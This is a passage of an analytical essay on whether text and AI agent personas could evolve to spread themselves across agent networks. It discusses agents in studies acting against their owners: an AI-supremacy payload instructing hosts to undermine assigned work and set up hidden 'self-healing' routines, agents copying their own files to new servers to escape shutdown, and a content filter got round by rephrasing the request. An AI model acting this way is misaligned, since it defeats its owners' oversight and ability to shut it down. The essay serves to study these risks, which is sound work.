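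Several frictions that slowed ideas on Moltbook were weak or absent on the July board. Agents treated strangers as peers, and what they read there often helped with their own tasks. They adopted signatures only on July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Competition between posts mattered less because so many served the same few projects, although the board became crowded enough to make mailboxes worthwhile. There was also almost no variety among the models, and no large group of agents ran on a model as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in the virus chain. Such a group might have slowed recruitment.

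## Could text come to spread as if it pursued a goal?

The agents planned the backup pages on the programmers' wiki so that they would have the answers for their tests, but someone who saw only those pages might have thought the text was trying to survive. In goal-directed propagation, the way text spreads changes to get around obstacles, so that copying continues whether or not anything wants it to. Selection among many copies could produce those changes, and so could a host that plans or an agent that copies itself.

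### Three cases and one test

A chain letter's threat of death looks designed to get the letter copied. Its first author may have intended that. But if only some letters contained a threat, and frightened readers made more copies, threats would become common even if nobody intended it.

A payload can also give its host the goal of spreading it, and the host then plans how to do so. The AI-supremacy payload that Papadopoulos and colleagues used in the coding team explicitly gave hosts this goal. It included replies for hosts to use with teammates who wanted to finish their work first, and instructions to measure success by how little assigned work the team produced. It also included instructions to create hidden routines that would preserve the ideology, but left the details to the host. One agent recorded in its memory file that it had set up a "self-healing" program to monitor the file that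 held the ideology.

Finally, an agent can copy the files that define it. For example, an OpenClaw agent could set up a second server and upload its own SOUL.md there. It wouldn't need to persuade anyone, because it would start the new host itself.

One can tell these cases apart by blocking the usual route of copying and seeing whether copying resumes by another means. This test is based on two marks of goal-directed behaviour from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose work Okasha (2022) discusses in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means that it compensates for disturbances, as the body does when it keeps the water content of the blood steady.

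Nagel wanted to exclude from goal-directed behavior a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. It ends up in the same place wherever it starts, but only because of the bowl's shape. Attractors in retelling work much like the bowl. If an owner deletes every note about spirals and the agent is soon writing about spirals again, that isn't a response to the deletion, because the model tends to write about spirals anyway. A text that already had copies on three sites also fails the test if it merely survives the deletion of one, because the test requires something to change as a result of the route being closed.

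| Example | If someone closes a route | What makes the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Chain letter, no photocopier | The wording stays the same, though versions suited to another route may become common later | Selection among copies |
| AI-supremacy payload, no messaging tool | The host could write the text into shared files | The host's planning |
| Agent copying its files, hosting company refuses | The agent could apply to another company | The agent's planning |

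The chain letter is a less clear case than it appears in the table. A reader who fears the threat and finds the photocopier broken may type the letter out again, and in that case the host is planning.

Nobody seems to have run this test on a payload. In the coding team, some hosts switched from sending messages to writing scripts, but messages still worked. A proper test would remove the messaging tool halfway through a run and compare hosts with agents that had read the payload without adopting it, because agents can have their own reasons to preserve a text. The wiki agents got around deletion, but they would presumably have protected any page with useful answers, so the aim did not come from the text.

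### What "as if" commits us to

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who doesn't know a chess program's code can still expect it to protect its queen. On Dennett's view, the stance is justified when it gives good predictions. It should give good predictions for an agent that hosts the AI-supremacy payload, since we would expect the agent to try the shared files once messages stop working. For a single chain letter, it predicts nothing we could not learn by reading the letter.

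According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha identifies three kinds of fact that could make such talk appropriate: behaviour can be directed at goals, it can respond flexibly to the surroundings, and an organism can have adaptations, which are traits that give it an advantage and evolved for that reason. A cactus has no plans, but it has spines because they protected earlier cacti from animals. Okasha thinks that genes have adaptations but neither of the other two properties, and the same is true of a text.

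Saying that a chain letter "wants" copies means that it contains a threat because earlier letters with threats left more copies. Such a claim about a text's history can be false. For example, the references to nodes and protocols in the payloads of *Mind Viruses* looked like an adaptation, but most of them came from the habits of the model that wrote the payloads.

Okasha also separates an organism's goal from the function of its behaviour. Some plankton move up and down during the day in response to light, but they probably benefit from something correlated with the light level, such as safety from predators. A host's goal can differ from a payload's function in the same way. When an agent saved the cryptocurrency payload, its goal was to keep a tradition going, but it made another copy of an advertisement. If its owner had asked about its aims, the agent could have given an honest and harmless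 answer.

Two of Okasha's restrictions matter for text. He accepts agent-like descriptions of the things that selection produces, but warns against applying them to selection itself, which doesn't plan ahead. He also requires unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they serve a single overall goal. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, even in people. Agents that host a payload often have little unity. In the virus chain, many had both a payload containing instructions to recruit and a half-finished coding task, and they went back to the task.

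Peter Godfrey-Smith has accused biologists of "Darwinian paranoia" when they think in terms of agents and agendas. According to *Agential thinking*, a paper on the dangers of thinking this way, Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given neither good examples nor an extended argument. Language models supply some examples. A phrase that keeps appearing on a forum can look like a strategy even though it comes from the site's instructions.

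### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting text of this kind rests on four premises:

1. Text that gets itself copied can arise without a designer.
2. Variants of such a text differ in how well they spread, and their copies inherit the difference.
3. Selection has time to accumulate improvements before models and platforms change.
4. Hosts that reason change the text in useful directions, so it adapts faster than random errors would allow.

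If all four hold, some texts should keep getting better at spreading, and many of them should come to include instructions for getting around obstacles, even though nobody planned it.

### Can self-copying text arise without a designer?

In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) looked for such text by repeatedly feeding small models their own output. They ran each model 15 times and counted the steps until the same text recurred at regular intervals. Qwen, with half a billion parameters, took a median of 13 steps, and TinyDolphin, with about a billion, took 21. Mistral, with seven billion, lasted 191 steps on average. In the example they print, Mistral kept changing small details, such as "essential" to "vital", so the text repeated in meaning but not word for word. The smaller models tended to settle on offers of help, such as "If you need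 anything else, please let me know."

They also set up a small pool of texts, which they call a soup. A model replies to some of the texts, and its reply replaces one of them. With Qwen and TinyDolphin, the pool converged on texts that differed only by a space or a line break. In another run, all three models started with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. After more than 900 messages, they were analysing faulty code for the layout of a web page.

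It is doubtful that these texts are replicators. When a model reads only its own last output, there are no competing variants for selection to act on. The offers of help probably recurred because training had made the models likely to offer help, whatever text came before. Stenzel and colleagues write that some patterns became established because they included appeals to other agents to repeat them, but the examples they print are mostly polite offers and agreement.

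The spread of English in the soup is a better candidate. Mistral answered in the language it was given, and Qwen did so for English and Chinese, but TinyDolphin answered everything in English. English texts therefore stayed English while texts in other languages could be converted, and the pool soon contained only English. English was copied more successfully than the other languages, though this was the spread of a language and not of a particular text.

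Experiments with computer programs give stronger evidence that copying can arise unaided. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs on a grid started as random bytes. The system mutated them and influenced which ones interacted, but never copied them. Over a million rounds, self-copying programs still appeared and took over the grid, overwriting programs that could not copy themselves, even those that were good at the researchers' tasks. This result is only suggestive for prose, because a computer runs a program exactly as written, while a language model may ignore or rewrite a text.

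The argument can hold without this premise. People and models already write self-copying text on purpose, such as the invitation to m/askmoltys, and selection could start with that text.

### Do variants pass on their advantages?

The best evidence that changes to a text can help it spread comes from the 20-hop runs in *Mind Viruses*, where some altered versions of two payloads converted more newcomers than the originals did. Besides the growing list of earlier hosts, one successful version included the name of the agent that had introduced the protocol and an instruction to trust it. Another added a section explaining that the chain works only if each host understands why it is choosing to continue. Nobody tested these additions separately, so we do not know which helped.

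A version of the text could have lasted to the twentieth hop by chance. Each hop had 20 meetings, of which about half succeeded, so there were only about ten hosts at a time. In a population of ten, a change that makes no difference to how well the text spreads still has about one chance in ten of taking over. The follow-up tests are more informative because they used 50 meetings per version. But if two versions each convert about half of the newcomers, their results still have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The tests also covered only one hop, so they did not show whether the new hosts would be equally good at converting others.

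A model told to make these payloads spread had already improved them. The runs suggest that an engineered payload can improve somewhat without further engineering, but they are weak evidence that a chance remark on a forum would start to improve.

Ordinary language does suit evolution in one way, because it tolerates changes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes tiny models that reproduce by writing out a program that trains the next model. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 copies were exact, and all the others contained fatal errors, because almost any change breaks a program. Hintze then added comments that the computer ignores. An error in one comment did no damage, and all 20 offspring of the altered model inherited it. A payload in English can tolerate many more changes than code can, and some of those changes affect how well it spreads.

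Hintze points out that most changes that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to favour more accurate copying. Organisms never copy themselves perfectly, but a language model can make perfect copies of its own weights, and its evolution then stops. A payload could also stop evolving if all its hosts obeyed an instruction to copy it exactly. The instruction would protect a good version, but would also keep it from changing when a new model or a warning made it obsolete. Some versions of the cryptocurrency payload gave permission to alter the text, which Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest may have helped it to evolve.

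### Is there enough time?

Suppose a new variant makes up 1 percent of all copies and leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than its rivals. If copying is accurate, the variant takes about 48 generations to reach half of all copies. That is eleven months at one generation a week, the rate assumed earlier for human relays, and eight days at six generations a day.

The Spiral Personas had about 18 weeks, much less than eleven months, between their surge in early April 2025 and OpenAI's first retirement of GPT-4o in August. At one generation a week, the same variant would have grown from 1 percent to only about 5 percent in that time.

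OpenAI then removed the remaining hosts in stages. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, a post from April 2026, OpenAI trained its models against supporting awakened personas, later sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally switched off GPT-4o in the chat interface despite protests. The prompts were still available and some users badly wanted their companions back, but pasting old conversations into other models generally did not reproduce the same character.

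Many people conclude that Spiral Personas were a habit of GPT-4o that faded with it, and the model's habits probably do account for most of what happened. The decline fits this explanation well, but it would also fit if the text itself had helped produce the personas and then lost the only model it worked well on. A fixed habit cannot explain why the surge came eleven months after the model's release, although a change to the model during that time could. Some seeds and condensed personas did work on other models, but only in a few informal trials. On either explanation, a text that depends on one model can disappear when a company withdraws that model.

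This outcome may be harder to repeat. The post attributes it to three circumstances: OpenAI controlled the weights and the hardware, it was willing to train against the personas, and no other developer hosted them. If a persona runs well on a model with downloadable weights, its users can keep running the old version indefinitely.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas predicted that by late 2026, strains would differ in how they worked and not just in style. Some would maintain long relationships with users while others burned out fast, and some would suit Reddit while others suited Discord. He wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform by then, this would be evidence against strong selection.

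As of December 2026, nobody seems to have documented such strains, but nobody seems to have surveyed the personas systematically either. There are also fewer of them to survey. In the comments on the essay, a moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI estimated that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Douglas had written that strains might take longer to appear if few people were affected and each generation took days or weeks, but that parasitology would then still not be a very useful frame for predicting what happens. The lack of documented strains is therefore weak evidence about what selection could do among fast agents, but it does count against the idea that selection had already shaped the Spiral Personas much.

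Douglas also predicted that if companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would appear within months. OpenAI did suppress them, and they visibly declined, though subtle personas would be hard to find. Douglas also expected features useful for copying, such as a desire for continuity, to outlast decoration such as spirals. The payloads in *Mind Viruses* roughly fit this prediction, since persistence was a much more common theme in them than resonance. But they are poor evidence of selection because the model that wrote them favoured the same themes from the start.

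Agents could get through more than 500 generations in three months, so replacing models need not stop selection. A text would also have to keep R at 1 or more for that long, which is harder, and no payload on Moltbook seems to have done so.

### Do hosts that reason speed up adaptation?

Random errors seldom improve a text. A host that reasons can ask why the last agent refused and change the argument accordingly.

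The automated searches in *Mind Viruses* show what language models can achieve when they revise payloads. For the virus chain, Kimi K2.5 read the messages from each leading payload's most successful run, considered its weaknesses and wrote three new versions. The experimenters kept the best three payloads from each round and usually continued for up to 14 rounds. This search failed to find a file-deleting payload that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. The experimenters then used Claude Code, which found one by revising a single payload at a time and reading the transcripts after each trial. Papadopoulos and colleagues think that Claude Code made better use of the transcripts, but the model behind it was also more capable.

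A host on a real network would lack most of these advantages. The experimenters told the models to make the payload spread, gave them scores and showed them how the recipients had reacted. An ordinary host sees its own conversation and little of what happens afterwards. It also edits text for reasons other than making it spread, so even an intelligent edit doesn't necessarily make the text more contagious. Such edits turned payloads about AI rights and American dominance into milder claims that the hosts accepted more readily.

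A payload could give its host a goal to pursue. Douglas suggests that a pattern could adapt faster than in biology if it included advice to try different approaches and see what works. The host would still need feedback, but on a forum it could see which of its posts drew replies.

Some of Douglas's readers thought that this would leave selection with little effect. The reader who credited training rather than Darwinian selection added that a capable model can adopt or drop parasitic tactics to suit its goals. Another pointed out that a model can improve a message directly by predicting how its readers will respond. On this view, the message's ancestry matters little, because any model with the same training and goals could write an equally good one.

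Douglas replied that selection and deliberate design are not strict alternatives. People learned to prepare food in ways that worked long before they knew why, and the process as a whole was far more powerful than any one person's reasoning. He says he is very unsure, but he expects the same of AI memes, because a single agent can think through only a small part of the possibilities and gets poor feedback. Selection would therefore still account for much of how these memes develop.

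This reply explains how selection could add to what models work out for themselves, but does not show that selection has done so. In the searches, the models rewrote the payloads and the experimenters selected among them, so we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed. Running the same search twice, once keeping the best payloads in each round and once keeping payloads at random, could separate the two. If the second search did nearly as well, the models' reasoning would explain most of the improvement.

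### Agents that copy their own files

Copying whole agents would avoid the need for persuasion. In *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), eggsyntax points out that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the program. The weights of a large model are harder to copy, because they might take up a terabyte and their owners guard them.

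In the essay's example, Alice tells her agent BobClaw to copy itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her hosting account to create a server, installs OpenClaw, uploads its personality files and starts the new agent. The copy also needs a language model, which it can get through an account with a provider or by running an open model. If the first hosting company refused, BobClaw could try another, and some offer free servers. BobClaw would then pass the blocked-route test, although the goal would be Alice's. The copying is more worrying if the files themselves tell every copy to make more, or if nobody is watching the copies.

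Money would limit the spread. Suppose an agent costs $5 a day to run. If it earns $4 a day, it eventually has to stop, however many copies it has made. If it earns $10, it can support itself and one copy, until the copies compete for the same work. Agents have tried prediction markets, paid odd jobs and new cryptocurrencies. According to eggsyntax, some have made money, while many have failed.

Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could each shut such agents down, but only if somebody notices them. An agent that does no visible harm looks like any other small web application that calls a language model. It could also switch to another provider or an open model. The essay compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money but do not threaten civilisation, and describes it as much less serious than a model escaping with its own weights.

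Eggsyntax expects improvement both from individual agents solving problems as they meet them and from selection favouring the agents that spread best. Hintze's argument implies that exact copying of an agent's files would provide no variation, but OpenClaw agents edit their identity and memory files between copies. Selection would then act on the whole set of files, so if one line helped an agent earn money, every other line would spread with it, including lines that did nothing for copying or slightly hindered it. By contrast, the spread of a payload sent between agents by message depends on the payload's own effects.

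### A persona that directed its own copying

The April 2026 experiment tried to copy a persona into a model's weights as well as its instructions. The researchers took an awakened persona from Reddit and fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it took on the persona readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked the persona what a successor should preserve, and wrote the user's side of 50 new conversations based on its answer. The persona wrote the replies. The researchers then trained a fresh GPT-4o on those 50 conversations.

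The researchers asked each model, without the persona's prompt, to rate seven descriptions of what it might be on a scale from −2 to 2. A model's score was its rating of the awakened description minus its average rating of the other six. The original GPT-4o scored −1.08, the researchers' own version 0.88, and the offspring 1.38. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.25 before being trained on the same conversations and 0.42 afterward.

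In a second test, the persona saw 50 pairs of replies and had to pick its own from each pair. It chose correctly in 58 percent of pairs when the other reply came from its offspring, and the post concludes that the copy was faithful enough to fool the original. But with only 50 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 72 percent.

Much of the resemblance also came from the prompt. Both models had the persona's prompt in that comparison, and when the offspring answered without it, the persona picked its own reply 98 percent of the time. When an ordinary GPT-4o had the page-long prompt but no extra training, the persona mistook that model's replies for its own in 78 percent of pairs. The training did change which identity the offspring preferred.

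People and Sonnet ran most of the process, and no offspring went on to direct a copy of its own, so the experiment shows one round of assisted copying. The post argues that personas on current models would need much less help. That is plausible for the technical steps, since agents already write and run training code, but the post does not show that a persona would start the process unasked.

### Would more capable hosts refuse?

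A more capable host may be better at spreading a text, but it may also be better at recognising what the text does. The virus chain didn't settle this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted and GPT-5.4 did not. Douglas hopes that smarter models will be less willing to let a text use them, but he thinks this improvement would come more slowly than some strains can evolve. His worry is reasonable for a text that already spreads well, but owners can add a warning like the one in *Mind Viruses* without waiting for a new model.

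Whether a request for copying succeeds can also depend on how it is made. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all of Hintze's self-replicating programs while working as a coding agent, but when Hintze asked the same model for one directly, its provider's content filter blocked the request. Of nine leading models that received the request, five wrote a working program. An agent might likewise refuse to carry out a "survival protocol" but copy the same files when its instructions describe the job as a backup.

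If more models refused to copy self-spreading text, selection would favour texts that agents pass on for other reasons, such as usefulness at work. Papadopoulos and colleagues caution that their search was unlikely to find texts this subtle.
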